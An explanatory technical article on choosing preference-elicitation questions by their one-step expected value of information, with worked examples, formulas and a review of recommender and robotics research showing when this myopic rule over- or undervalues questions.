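# Choosing preference questions by their one-step expected value of information, and the biases this introduces

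## Learning what someone wants by asking questions

Preference elicitation means asking a person questions to find out what they want, so that a system can decide or act on their behalf. An online shop might show a customer two products and ask which is closer to what they want, and a robot might demonstrate two ways of carrying a cup and ask its owner to pick one. People tire of questions quickly, and many questions would make no difference to what the system does next, so the system has to choose its questions carefully. A common rule is to ask the question whose answer is expected to improve the system's decision the most, assuming no other question will follow. This rule takes little computation, but it rates some questions too low and others too high, depending on the circumstances.

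The system doesn't know the person's *reward function*, a rule that assigns each outcome or action a number for how much the person wants it. (Decision analysts usually call it a utility function.) Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, pointed out that these functions can vary widely between users even when everything else about the decision is the same. People also can't simply state their own reward functions. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, worked on medical decisions, where different interviewing techniques gave very different results for the same patient and many patients answered inconsistently even after training.

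Watching a person instead of asking questions also leaves gaps in what a robot learns about their preferences. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a user who teaches a robot to carry a mug of coffee by demonstration and pays little attention to how close the mug comes to a human. The robot can learn from the demonstrations what to do about the laptop on the table, but they may mislead it about the human.

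### Beliefs, questions and answers

A system that accounts for its uncertainty about what a person wants keeps a *belief*, a probability distribution over the reward functions the person might have. For example, an assistant booking a train ticket might consider only two possibilities. If the person wants speed, the express has a reward of 2 and the slow train 0, and if the person wants to save money, the rewards are reversed. Based on past customers, the assistant assigns a probability of 70% to speed and 30% to saving money.

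In a *preference query*, the person chooses between two or more options, here the express and the slow train. The older medical literature favoured a version called the standard gamble, in which a patient chooses either to live with some condition for certain or to take a pill that cures it with probability p and otherwise causes a painless death. The choice shows whether the patient's utility for the condition is above or below p, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health.

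To learn from a reply, the system needs a *response model*: the assumed probability of each answer given the person's true reward function. Bayes' rule then says how the belief should change. The new probability of each reward function R is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the answer under R:

P(R | answer) ∝ P(answer | R) × P(R)

If people never made mistakes, one answer would settle the ticket question. They do make them, and the usual response model makes mistakes likelier the closer the two options are in reward. It goes by the names logistic, Boltzmann and, for pairs, Bradley–Terry:

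P(person picks A over B | R) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

The precision parameter β, which many papers call the rationality coefficient, sets how closely the choice follows the reward. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows they become almost certain to pick the better one. In the ticket example with β = 1, someone who wants speed picks the express 88% of the time, and someone who wants to save money picks it 12% of the time. If the person picks the slow train, the probability that they want to save money rises from 30% to 76%, and the assistant books the slow train. With β = 0.25 the same reply is much weaker evidence, because each kind of person picks their own better option only 62% of the time. The probability that they want to save money rises only to 41%, and the express remains the better choice.

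A record of choices is not enough to determine β, so someone has to choose its value. Doubling β and halving every reward leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so choices identify only the product of the two, as *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) sets out formally. Estimating β separately requires a calibration task whose reward function is already known, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that the standard practice for language models that learn from human comparisons is to fix one value for the overall noisiness of the feedback.

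Setting β too high is riskier than setting it too low. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) proves that when a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of their true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. A system with β set too high can therefore become confident in the wrong reward function after very few mistakes, while a low setting makes it more cautious. A single β may also be too crude. Merker and colleagues give each feature of the options its own β, set to zero for features the person ignored when answering.

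### What an answer is worth

An answer can change a belief a lot and still be useless for making a decision. Claude Shannon's theory of communication measures information by probabilities alone, so, as Ronald Howard remarked, losing all one's assets in the stock market and having whale steak for supper carry the same information if they are equally likely. Howard wanted to count the consequences too. In *Information Value Theory*, a 1966 paper reprinted in Howard and Matheson (1984), *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis*, he defined the value of a piece of information as the increase in expected profit from learning it before choosing. By this definition, information has no value if the same act would be best whatever the decision-maker learned.

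The paper's example is a company bidding for a contract that goes to the lowest bidder. The company's own cost is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anything between 0 and 2. With no further information, the company's best bid is 5/4, for an expected profit of 27/96. If it learned its cost before bidding, it would bid 1 plus half that cost, and its expected profit would rise to 28/96, a gain of 1/96. If it instead learned the lowest rival bid, it would go just below that bid whenever the bid exceeded the company's expected cost of 1/2, and otherwise stay out. Its expected profit would then be 54/96, a gain of 27/96.

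Knowing the rival's bid is worth 27 times as much as knowing the cost, though the bid's range is only twice as wide, because the company can use the bid to control whether it wins. Knowing both is worth 29/96, slightly more than the sum of the two separate gains. The combined value of two pieces of information can differ from the sum of their separate values even when the unknowns are independent, as they are here.

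A clairvoyant supplies *perfect information*, which removes all doubt about some quantity. Ordinary sources supply *imperfect information*, such as a cost estimate or a person's fallible answer. Howard used the value of perfect information as an upper bound on the value of imperfect information, since no study of a quantity can be worth more than knowing it for certain.

The value of a question also has a ceiling in the ticket example. If the assistant acts on its initial belief, it books the express and expects a reward of 1.4, which is 70% of 2. If it knew for certain what the person wanted, it would always get 2, so perfect information is worth 0.6. One answer at β = 1 raises the expected reward to 1.76, so it is worth 0.36. One answer at β = 0.25 is worth nothing, because the assistant books the express whether the probability of thrift rises to 41% or falls to 21%.

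The same reasoning explains Boutilier's observation that a system can usually make an optimal decision without knowing the whole reward function. Each question in Boutilier's model has a *query cost*, which covers such things as the person's time and mental effort and is measured in the same units as reward. A question is worth asking only if the value of the answer exceeds the query cost, so the system can safely ignore any detail that would add less than that.

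### From one question to many

A question that is worth nothing on its own can be valuable if the system may ask another. Suppose β is still 0.25 and the assistant asks two questions of this kind, with the usual assumption that the answers are independent given the person's reward function. Two replies in favour of the slow train raise the probability of thrift to 54%, which is enough to change the booking. The pair of questions is worth about 0.03, although the first alone is worth zero. The value of each question therefore depends on what the system would ask after each possible reply, through to the end of the conversation. Boutilier accordingly treated elicitation as a sequential decision problem, in which the system at every turn either asks again or stops and decides. Formally, this is a partially observable Markov decision process, a planning problem in which the true state (here the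 reward function) is never observed directly.

Exact planning is practical only for very small problems. A planner that looks several steps ahead has to consider every action and possible reply at each step, so the computation grows exponentially with the number of steps, as the survey *Online Planning Algorithms for POMDPs* (2014) shows. With 100 possible questions and two answers to each, there are 200 branches after one question, 40,000 after two and 8 million after three. Real systems often have far more questions. A shop with 10,000 products has about 50 million pairs it could ask a customer to compare. In *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020) considered that an exhaustive search for the best single question would take too much computation even for moderately large catalogues.

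Chajewska and colleagues introduced the shortcut to preference elicitation, applying it to decisions about prenatal testing. The two available tests for Down's syndrome both carried a risk of miscarriage, so whether a woman should have either depended heavily on how she felt about that risk and about having a child with the syndrome. Yet doctors tended to recommend testing to every woman over 35. Chajewska and colleagues treated each patient's utilities as random variables and estimated their distribution from interviews with 51 pregnant women. Their program computed the best course of action under the current distribution, asked the standard-gamble question with the highest one-step value, updated the distribution, and repeated these steps until the expected loss from stopping fell below a threshold.

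The model had 108 outcomes, but the program needed few questions. Depending on the mother's age, it asked an average of between 2.3 and 3.9 questions at the looser of two thresholds and between 5.9 and 9.0 at the stricter one. At the stricter threshold, the average loss was at most 0.015 on a utility scale from 0 to 1. The worst cases took 16 questions. These figures come from utilities already on record, not from live interviews, and the experiment didn't test a method that planned several questions ahead. The results are good evidence that one-step selection can work well, but they don't show how much it loses by not planning ahead. Chajewska and colleagues called their score the "myopic" value of a question and described the full value, which accounts for every combination of future questions and answers, as "intractable".

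*Myopic selection* is still common. Vendrov and colleagues used it for recommender systems as the simpler, commonly used alternative to solving the sequential problem. In robotics, *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) describes the best adaptive sequence of questions as the ideal, but has the robot choose each question greedily, considering only what it will believe after the next answer. In 2026, Merker and colleagues still choose one question at a time, but they score each question by how much its answer is expected to reduce uncertainty about the reward function, whether or not that would affect a decision.

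### The value of a situation and the value of a question

When judging how far this shortcut can mislead, it is easy to confuse the value of a situation with the value of a question. The value of a situation is the reward the system can expect from here on, given its belief. The value of a question is the average value of the situations to which the possible answers would lead, minus the value of carrying on without asking. Because of this subtraction, an error in the value of a situation can produce an error of the opposite sign in the value of a question.

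If the earlier assistant with β = 1 can ask its question only today, must book tomorrow, and will get no other news of the person's wishes, then carrying on without asking is worth 1.4 and asking is worth 1.76, so the question is worth 0.36. If the software instead computes values as if the person's true reward function will be revealed overnight, it values the situation without the question at 2, which is 0.6 too high. It also values the situation after the question at 2, so it calculates that the question is worth zero.

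Planning researchers long ago found this effect in QMDP, an approximation that assumes all uncertainty disappears after one step. *Value-Function Approximations for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2011) explains that QMDP never undervalues a situation, because a planner cannot do better with less information. Yet according to the survey of online planning, actions that only gather information always look suboptimal under QMDP's values. However, a footnote in *Value-Function Approximations* notes that a controller acting directly on these values avoids investigative actions in some problems but may choose them in others.

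The opposite assumption is that the system will learn nothing after the present question. It never overestimates the value of a situation, but it can overestimate or underestimate the value of a question. If the person is going to write overnight and say what they want, today's question is worth nothing, but its value under this assumption is 0.36. If instead β is 0.25 and the assistant may ask a second question, the first question's value under the same assumption is zero, even though the two questions together are worth 0.03. *Active Reward Learning from Online Preferences* (Myers, Bıyık and Sadigh, 2023), in which a robot asks questions during a task, makes both kinds of assumption at once. It calls the resulting errors optimistic and pessimistic, and suggests that they may partly cancel.

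## Computing the one-step value of a question

The expected value of information (EVOI) of a question is the expected reward of the best decision after hearing the answer, minus the expected reward of the best decision without it. A system that chooses questions by this score goes through six steps:

1. List the candidate questions.
2. For each question, predict how likely each answer is, by averaging the response model over the belief.
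3. For each possible answer, update the belief with Bayes' rule as if the person had just given that answer.
4. Find the decision with the highest expected reward under each updated belief.
5. Average these highest rewards, weighting each by the probability of its answer.
6. Subtract the expected reward of the best decision under the present belief.

For a question q with possible answers r, the result is

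EVOI(q) = Σ_r P(r | q) max_a E[U(a) | r] − max_a E[U(a)]

where a ranges over the available decisions and U(a) is the uncertain reward of decision a. Under myopic selection, the system asks the question with the highest EVOI, as long as that exceeds the query cost.

### A worked example

Suppose a system has to choose one of three plans for a person. There is a 60% chance that the person wants plan A, in which case A has a reward of 10 and B has a reward of 0. There is a 40% chance that they want plan B, in which case those rewards are swapped. Plan C is a compromise with a reward of 7 in either case. Without asking a question, the system expects a reward of 6 from A, 4 from B and 7 from C, so it chooses C.

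The system could ask, "A or B?" If the answer is perfectly reliable, the system will always choose the plan the person wants and get 10, so the question is worth 10 − 7 = 3.

Now suppose people name the plan they want only 80% of the time. The probability of hearing "A" is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.56. By Bayes' rule, the chance that someone who answers "A" wants A is 0.48/0.56, or about 86%. The same steps for the answer "B" complete the table.

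| Answer | Probability | Chance the person wants A | Expected reward of A | Expected reward of B | Expected reward of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | 0.56 | 86% | **8.57** | 1.43 | 7 |
| "B" | 0.44 | 27% | 2.73 | **7.27** | 7 |

The system would choose A after the answer "A" and B after the answer "B". Its average reward would be 0.56 × 8.57 + 0.44 × 7.27 = 8.0, so the question is worth 1.0. An error rate of one in five therefore removes two thirds of the question's value. If reliability falls below 78%, C becomes the best choice again after "B". Below 61%, C is also the best choice after "A", so the question is worth nothing.

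A program can skip the division by the answer's probability in Bayes' rule, because the averaging step multiplies by the same probability. The 8.0 is 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 from the people who want A and get it, plus 0.4 × 0.8 × 10 from the people who want B and get it.

The system could also ask "A or C?" or "B or C?". Under the logistic response model, 80% reliability on a reward difference of 10 corresponds to a precision β of about 0.14. With that β, "A or C?" is worth 0.32 and "B or C?" is worth 0.19. Some people make more mistakes on these questions because the two options are closer in reward for them. For example, someone who wants A picks it over C only 60% of the time. If people never made mistakes, each of the three questions would reveal what the person wants and be worth 3. The ranking of the questions in this example therefore comes entirely from the response model, so a wrong β can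 change which question the system asks as well as its estimate of the answer's value.

The best decision after an answer may also be an option the question didn't mention. If the person picks C in "B or C?", the system should choose A, because turning down B is evidence that they want A.

EVOI is never negative when the system computes it exactly. Whatever the answer, the system can still choose the plan it would have chosen without asking, and that plan's expected reward, averaged over the answers, is the same as before the question. EVOI also never exceeds the value of perfect information, which is 3 here. A score outside this range indicates a bug or an approximation error.

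### Where the maximum belongs

The formula first takes the expected reward of each decision, then the maximum over decisions, because the system has to choose one decision after each answer while several reward functions are still possible. Putting the maximum inside the expectation would give E[max_a U(a) | r], which is the expected reward if the system already knew the person's reward function and could choose the best decision for it.

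In the example, this version gives 10 after the answer "A", 10 after the answer "B" and 10 before the question, so "A or B?" appears to be worth 0. Every other question gets the same score. By the law of total expectation, averaging a conditional expectation over all the answers returns the original expectation:

Σ_r P(r | q) E[max_a U(a) | r] = E[max_a U(a)]

Subtracting the value before the question then always leaves zero. If a program misplaces the maximum only when computing the value after the answer, it instead scores every question at 10 − 7 = 3, the value of perfect information, however unreliable the answers are.

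The maximum is inside the expectation in Equation 3 of the arXiv version of the robotics paper by Myers and colleagues, and also in the derivation in its appendix. The derivation starts from the value of a state under a known reward function, max_a Q(s, a; ω), where Q is the long-run reward of taking action a in state s and ω stands for the reward function. It then averages this value over the belief before and after the answer. Yet in the text, Myers and colleagues describe a robot that takes the action with the highest average Q, and they define a question's value as the expected improvement in the average Q of the action taken. The formula that matches this description is

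EVOI(q) = Σ_r P(r | q) max_a E[Q(s, a; ω) | r] − max_a E[Q(s, a; ω)]

The error probably didn't affect the experiments, but a question selector built from the printed equation would never ask anything. The simulated car asked a question only when the question's score exceeded 0.05, and the block-pushing robot used a threshold of 0.03. With the printed equation, neither would have asked any questions, yet in the driving study with 22 participants the car asked about eight on average. The software therefore probably used a different formula, most likely the one in the text.

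### When the decision is a whole policy

In a longer task, the decision is a *policy*, a rule that gives the action to take in every state the system might reach. Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, in *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain* (2010), worked out the one-step value for this case. Their agent, such as a robotic vehicle, works for a human operator who is too busy to supervise it all the time, so it has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. They defined the gain from an answer r as

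Gain(r) = E[V(π_r) | r] − E[V(π₀) | r]

where V(π) is the long-run reward of following policy π from the present state, π₀ is the best policy under the present belief, and π_r is the best policy after the answer. The Expected Myopic Gain of a question is the average of this gain over the possible answers. The agent asks the question with the highest expected gain after subtracting the query cost, and asks nothing if no question is worth its cost.

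Both terms of the gain use the updated belief, because bad news would otherwise look like a loss. Suppose a robot can enter a room whose reward is either 10 or 0, with equal probability, or stay outside for a reward of 3. Without further information, it would enter and expect 5. If the operator reveals that the room is worth 0, the robot stays outside and gets 3. The gain is 3, because the robot would otherwise have entered and got nothing. Measured against the 5 it expected earlier, the same answer would look like a loss of 2. If the operator reveals a reward of 10, the gain is 0, since the robot would have entered anyway. The average gain is 1.5, the same as the EVOI formula gives. The two formulas always agree on the value of a question, but the gain formula also shows which answers would change the robot's behaviour.

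Finding π_r could take a lot of computation, because the agent needs a new policy for every possible answer. When only the rewards are uncertain, the agent can plan for the average reward function instead of considering each possible one separately. This works because the rewards don't affect how often a fixed policy is expected to visit each state. The policy's expected long-run reward is the sum of each state's reward times its expected number of visits, with later visits counting for less if the agent discounts the future. Averaging this sum over the belief gives the same sum with average rewards in it. The agent must average the rewards before it plans. In the example with three plans, planning for the average rewards gives C, with an expected reward of 7. Finding the best plan for each reward function and then averaging makes the same mistake as a misplaced maximum and gives 10.

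Cohn and colleagues note that when the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, which describe how its actions affect the world, the shortcut is still exact if the agent can never return to a state. If it can return, the shortcut is only an approximation, because the agent may depend on the same unknown probability several times, and averaging the square of a probability doesn't generally give the same result as squaring its average. They used random sampling to average over answers and possible worlds, and found that 200 samples were enough for questions about transitions and 500 for questions about rewards.

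Cohn and colleagues proved that the question with the highest expected gain, net of its cost, is the best one to ask under two conditions:

- The agent can ask exactly one question in its current state.
- After the answer, the agent commits to a policy and never changes it.

The proof is that an agent whose knowledge will never change does best by following the policy with the highest expected reward under its belief, and expected gain measures how much each question improves that policy. Committing to one policy is a strong condition because it rules out both later questions and adapting to anything the agent discovers during the task. When these conditions fail, the score may be too high or too low.

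Cohn and colleagues tested the method on two small simulated problems, a seven-state tree and a nine-state grid. The operator always answered correctly, and the questions were directly about rewards or transition probabilities, so the answers were easier to learn from than comparisons. For questions about rewards in the grid, the selected question raised the agent's long-run reward by 1.23 on average, compared with 0.851 for a random question and 1.34 for the question that turned out best in hindsight. In the tree, the corresponding figures were 0.0576, 0.0530 and 0.0586, so choosing carefully made little difference.

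In the grid, the method asked about one of two squares. The agent had to cross at least one of them to reach the goal, so knowing the reward of either would help it choose a route. In the tree, it asked about the end state the agent had the most power to reach or avoid. Howard's company placed a high value on learning its rival's bid for a similar reason.

### The cost of checking every question

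Vendrov and colleagues estimate EVOI by drawing m reward functions at random from the belief and treating them as the only possibilities. If the catalogue has N items and each question asks the person to pick one of k items, scoring one question takes time proportional to N × m × k². For a database of 1,682 films, with 943 sampled reward functions and questions about pairs, that is roughly 6 million operations per question. Scoring all 1.4 million pairs took more than a day.

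One way to reduce the computation is to score only some of the questions. When a robot has a continuous range of actions, Myers and colleagues draw a fixed number of random pairs and ask about the highest-scoring pair if its score is above the threshold. Random sampling is easy to program but may miss good questions if they are rare.

### Good shortlists are good questions

A more efficient approach uses a connection between questions and recommendations. When an online shop shows a customer several products, it can treat them as a shortlist from which the customer takes one, or as a question about which product the customer likes best. *Optimal Bayesian Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Choice Query Sets* (Viappiani and Boutilier, 2010) proved that under very general assumptions the best shortlist of a given size is also the best question, even though a shortlist is meant to contain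 things the customer is likely to want and a question is meant to help the shop learn as much as possible.

The values of a set S for the two purposes differ in one place:

Value as a shortlist = Σ_x P(x | S) E[U(x) | x]

Value as a question = Σ_x P(x | S) max_a E[U(a) | x]

Here P(x | S) is the probability that the person picks item x from the set S, and the expectations are conditional on that pick. With a shortlist, the person gets the item they picked, whereas with a question, the system can then recommend anything in the catalogue, including that item. A set used as a question is therefore always worth at least as much as the same set used as a shortlist.

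If people always pick their favourite, any question can be turned into a shortlist worth at least as much by replacing each item with the recommendation the system would make if the person picked that item. Everyone who answered the original question would have received one of these recommendations, so they do at least as well when they can choose freely among them. No question can therefore be worth more than the best shortlist, and that shortlist is worth at least as much when used as a question.

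In the example with three plans, the best shortlist of two is A and B, because everyone can then get a reward of 10. The shortlist A and C is worth 8.8, and B and C is worth 8.2. "A or B?" is also a best question, as the theorem requires. But a best question doesn't always give a best shortlist. With error-free answers, "A or C?" is as good a question as "A or B?", even though A and C make a worse shortlist. C and A have the highest individual expected rewards, 7 and 6, but A and B make a better shortlist because together they cover more of what the person might want.

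Viappiani and Boutilier (2011) say in *Recommendation Sets and Choice Queries* that a shop can therefore show one set of products for both purposes and let the customer decide when to stop. They also proved a parallel result for systems that hold no probabilities over reward functions and instead try to limit the worst possible loss. In both cases, "best question" means the best one to ask if no others will follow.

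### Building a question one item at a time

The equivalence also saves computation, because the program can score a shortlist using only how good its items are, without searching the catalogue for the best recommendation after every possible answer, as it must to score a question.

Shortlists are also *submodular*, which means that adding an item helps a longer list no more than it helps a shorter one. A new item benefits only the people who like it better than everything already on the list, and there are fewer such people as the list grows. This makes it reasonable to build the list greedily, starting with the best single item and repeatedly adding whichever item improves the list most. Because an item's contribution can only shrink, its old score is an upper limit, so the program can save time by keeping old scores and skipping any item whose old score is too low for it to be the best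 addition.

For submodular problems of this kind, if rewards are never negative, a standard theorem guarantees that a greedy shortlist is worth at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best one. But this guarantee covers the shortlist's total value, and EVOI is that total minus the value of deciding now. In the example, the best shortlist is worth 10, so the theorem guarantees 6.3, which is less than the 7 the system can get without asking. The greedy method starts with C and then adds A, reaching 8.8. With error-free answers, "A or C?" is still worth the full 3, but with β at 0.14 it is worth 0.32, about a third as much as "A or B?"

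*Query iteration* improves an existing question by using the replacement step from the proof. The program replaces each item with the best recommendation after that item's answer, and repeats this until the set stops changing. Suppose it starts from "A or C?" and assumes error-free answers. If the best recommendation is plan A after the answer "A" and plan B after the answer "C", one step turns the question into "A or B?" The method can stop at a set that isn't the best, so its result depends on where it starts.

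In experiments with 506 items that Viappiani and Boutilier reported in 2011, these shortcuts reduced the computation from days to less than a second. Scoring every question exactly would have taken two weeks, and scoring every shortlist exactly would have taken two days. Greedy construction took 0.93 seconds, and query iteration took 0.05 seconds. In *On the Equivalence of Optimal Recommendation Sets and Myopically Optimal Query Sets*, Viappiani and Boutilier (2020) note that query iteration has no formal guarantee, although in practice it finds near-optimal sets much faster than the greedy method.

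### What mistakes do to the equivalence

Whether the equivalence holds when people make mistakes depends on how they make them. If they pick each inferior option with the same small probability, regardless of the rewards, the best shortlist is still the best question, though both may contain fewer than k items.

Under the logistic model, the probability of a mistake depends on how far apart the options are in reward, and the best shortlist is only approximately the best question. The expected loss from mistakes is bounded, because people often choose the worse option only when it is almost as good as the better one, and they rarely make mistakes that would lose them a lot. For a pair, the expected loss is greatest when the rewards differ by about 1.28/β, and it is then about 0.28/β. Asking about the shortlist that would be best without mistakes is therefore at most this much worse than asking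 the best question.

How useful this bound is depends on the stakes. In the three-plan example, it is about 2.0, twice the value of the best question, so it guarantees nothing useful. Viappiani and Boutilier report that the bound was surprisingly small in practice, and that searching as if people made no mistakes worked well even when they did.

The example suggests one reason to search under the error-free model. If query iteration uses the noisy model with β at 0.14, it can't improve "A or C?", because the best recommendation is A after the answer "A" and C after the answer "C". It stays with a question worth 0.32, while the error-free version finds the one worth 1.0. A sensible compromise is to generate candidates under the error-free model and score the most promising ones under the realistic model.

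### Searching with gradients

Greedy construction and query iteration still search the catalogue repeatedly, which becomes slow with millions of items. Vendrov and colleagues avoided this by allowing questions to include invented items. They describe each item by a list of numbers, such as its attributes or features learned from other customers' behaviour, and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. If the numbers can take any value, the estimated EVOI varies smoothly with them, and a program can improve a question by *gradient ascent*, repeatedly adjusting the numbers in the direction that raises the estimate fastest.

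The result is usually a question about items that don't exist, so the program has to replace them with real ones. Choosing the nearest real item to each invented one can work badly, because the two real items may differ only in ways that make the user's answer uninformative. The program instead uses the replacement step from query iteration. It finds the real item it would recommend after each possible answer and asks about those items.

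The fastest version that Vendrov and colleagues tried uses the items in the question as the recommendations that follow the answers. By the equivalence, this is exact for error-free answers and approximate for noisy ones. A slower version alternates between improving the question and searching the real catalogue for the best item to recommend after each answer.

The ranking of the methods depended on the data. In a simulation with 5,000 items, the best possible first question was worth 3.361 on average. Query iteration found questions worth 3.325, the alternating gradient method 3.266 and the greedy method 3.078. A very simple method draws two reward functions at random from the belief and asks the person to compare the item with the highest reward under each. It scored 3.269, about level with the alternating gradient method and well above the greedy method. On the film database, the alternating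 gradient method found first questions worth 0.083, while query iteration and the greedy method reached no more than 0.0725.

Gradient ascent can also stop at a question that is better than its neighbours but far from the best. With a catalogue of 200,000 books, gradient methods that started from questions splitting the sampled reward functions into equal groups found first questions worth about 0.076, while other methods found questions worth 0.089. The gradient methods became competitive again when they started from the items with the highest reward under randomly drawn reward functions.

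The gradient methods are faster than the greedy method only with large catalogues. On the film database, the greedy method took at most 0.04 seconds per question, while the gradient methods took about 0.9 to 2.7 seconds. With a million books, 500 sampled reward functions and five books per question, the greedy method took 17.6 seconds, the alternating gradient method 3.1 seconds and the fastest gradient method 1.0 second.

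Many useful questions are about only some attributes of an item. A customer may find it hard to compare two cars with dozens of attributes, or two films they haven't seen, but easy to say whether they would like a comedy or a drama. Vendrov and colleagues included such *partial comparisons*, assuming that people answer as if everything else about the options were equal. The shortlist shortcut doesn't apply here, since "comedy" isn't something the system can recommend. At every step of the gradient search, the program has to find the best real item to recommend after each possible answer, so these questions take more computation to find.

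## When the one-step value is too low: questions that pay only in combination

If no single answer to any available question would change which decision is best, every question has a one-step value of zero. A system that asks only when this value exceeds the query cost then never asks any, even when two or three answers together would lead it to a much better decision.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains the failure geometrically. When the system can choose from finitely many decisions, the beliefs under which a given decision is best form a solid, convex region. If the current belief is well inside that region, an answer that moves it only a little has no value. In the three-plan example, the compromise C is best when the chance that the person wants A is between 30% and 70%. The system starts at 60%, so an answer has value only if it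 could push that chance above 70% or below 30%.

### Boutilier's seven outcomes

Boutilier constructed an example in which this happens even if people never make mistakes. There are seven outcomes and seven decisions. Each of decisions 1 to 6 is a gamble between two equally likely outcomes. Decision 1 leads to outcome 1 or 2, decision 2 to outcome 2 or 3, and so on up to decision 6, which leads to outcome 6 or 1. Decision 7 always leads to outcome 7.

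The person belongs to one of six equally likely types. Type 1 likes outcomes 1 and 2, type 2 likes outcomes 2 and 3, and so on up to type 6, which likes outcomes 6 and 1, so each type has one gamble that suits it perfectly. A liked outcome has a reward between 0.9 and 1 (0.95 on average), a disliked one between 0 and 0.1 (0.05 on average), and outcome 7 between 0.7 and 0.8 for everyone (0.75 on average).

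For someone of type 1, gamble 1 is worth 0.95. Gambles 2 and 6 each include one liked outcome and are worth 0.5 each, and the other three are worth 0.05 each. Averaged over the six types, every gamble is worth (0.95 + 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.05)/6 = 0.35, so the system initially chooses the safe decision.

The system can ask standard-gamble questions about one outcome at a time. If the person answers without error, such a question can reveal whether they like that outcome.

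| What the system knows | Types still possible | Value of the best gamble | Value of the safe decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 6 | 0.35 | **0.75** |
| The person likes outcome 1 | 2 | 0.725 | **0.75** |
| The person dislikes outcome 1 | 4 | 0.50 | **0.75** |
| The person's type | 1 | **0.95** | 0.75 |

If the person likes outcome 1, they are of type 1 or type 6. Gamble 1 is then worth 0.95 or 0.5 with equal probability, an average of 0.725, which is just less than the safe decision is worth. Asking a more demanding question, such as whether the reward of outcome 1 is above some level close to 1, doesn't help, because a yes raises the value of gamble 1 towards 0.75 but never past it. Every question therefore has a one-step value of zero, and myopic selection takes the safe decision without asking anything.

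A short series of questions does much better. The system could first ask about outcome 1. If the person likes it, a question about outcome 2 distinguishes type 1 from type 6. If they dislike it, a question about outcome 3 separates types 2 and 3 from types 4 and 5, and one more question identifies the type. Two of the six types take two questions and the other four take three, so the average is 16/6, or about 2.67. No series of yes-or-no questions can identify one of six equally likely types with a lower average.

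Boutilier's query cost is 0.02 per question, which comes to 0.053 on average for the series. Without discounting, the system ends up with 0.95 − 0.053 = 0.897, compared with 0.75 for not asking. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, which Boutilier used in another example, the series would still be worth about 0.78.

In Boutilier's own run, people gave the wrong answer 3% of the time. A favourable answer about one outcome then raises the value of the best gamble only to 0.69, so the one-step values are still zero. Boutilier also computed a policy by planning ahead, and this policy did ask questions. On one path, the answers indicated that the person liked outcomes 6 and 5, and the policy chose gamble 5. On another, they indicated that the person disliked outcomes 6, 4 and 3, which leaves only type 1, and the policy chose gamble 1. In some runs the policy asked unnecessary questions because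 its estimates of their value were approximate.

### When answers are unreliable

Mistaken answers can cause the same failure in much simpler problems, as in the train-ticket example. In the three-plan example, if people answer correctly only 60% of the time, one answer to "A or B?" is worth nothing. Even the answer "A" raises the chance that the person wants A to only 69%, which makes plan A worth 6.9, slightly less than the 7 from plan C.

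Two answers of "A" raise the chance to 77%, and plan A is then worth 7.7. This happens 28% of the time, so a pair of answers is worth 0.28 × 0.71 = 0.20. After a first answer of "B", a second answer can't change the decision, so the system can stop. If it asks again only after "A", it asks 1.52 questions on average, and this strategy is worthwhile as long as each question costs less than about 0.13.

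These figures assume that the person's mistakes are independent. Someone who misunderstood a question may misunderstand it again, so the second question should test the same preference in a different way.

Further answers add value unevenly:

| Number of answers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total value | 0 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.59 |

The third answer adds almost nothing, because "A" has to lead "B" by at least two answers before the system chooses plan A. The fourth answer adds nearly as much as the second.

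The system has to look further ahead when answers are less reliable. At 55% reliability, even two answers of "A" leave the chance at 69%, so one or two answers are worth zero. Three answers are worth 0.04.

### Why small amounts of information can be worthless

Economists would call the value of information in these examples *non-concave*. A concave value has diminishing returns, meaning each additional amount of information adds no more than the one before. Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz proved in 1984 that the first small amount of information often adds nothing. If information is worth anything in such a case, its returns must increase over some range.

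Chade and Schlee (2001), in *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information*, set out the theorem's conditions. Let θ measure how informative an answer is, with θ = 0 meaning that it carries no information. The conditions are:

- There are finitely many possible states of the world and finitely many answers.
- In every state, the probability of each answer changes smoothly as θ rises from 0.
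- As θ falls to 0, the best decision after each answer approaches a single decision a₀, which is the best one without information.

The value of information then has a slope of zero at θ = 0. To see why, suppose θ rises slightly. Small adjustments to the decision have no first-order effect on the expected reward, because a₀ was already the best choice. What remains is the change in the answer probabilities while the system keeps choosing a₀:

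V′(0) = Σ_s P(s) U(a₀, s) Σ_y q′(y | s) = 0

Here q′(y | s) is the rate at which the probability of answer y changes in state s. The answer probabilities add up to one in every state, so these rates add up to zero.

The precision β in the logistic response model can serve as θ, because answers are random at β = 0 and their probabilities change smoothly with β. The theorem therefore applies when people often make mistakes in their comparisons.

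The third condition fails if two decisions are tied under the present belief, because even a slight change in belief can then switch the decision. If plan C had a reward of 6 instead of 7, it would tie with A. One answer at 60% reliability would then be worth 0.48 instead of nothing, and even an answer at 51% reliability would be worth 0.048. De Lara and Gilotte's *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* gives a condition on the information alone under which the first small amount of information is worthless, whatever the decision-maker's preferences.

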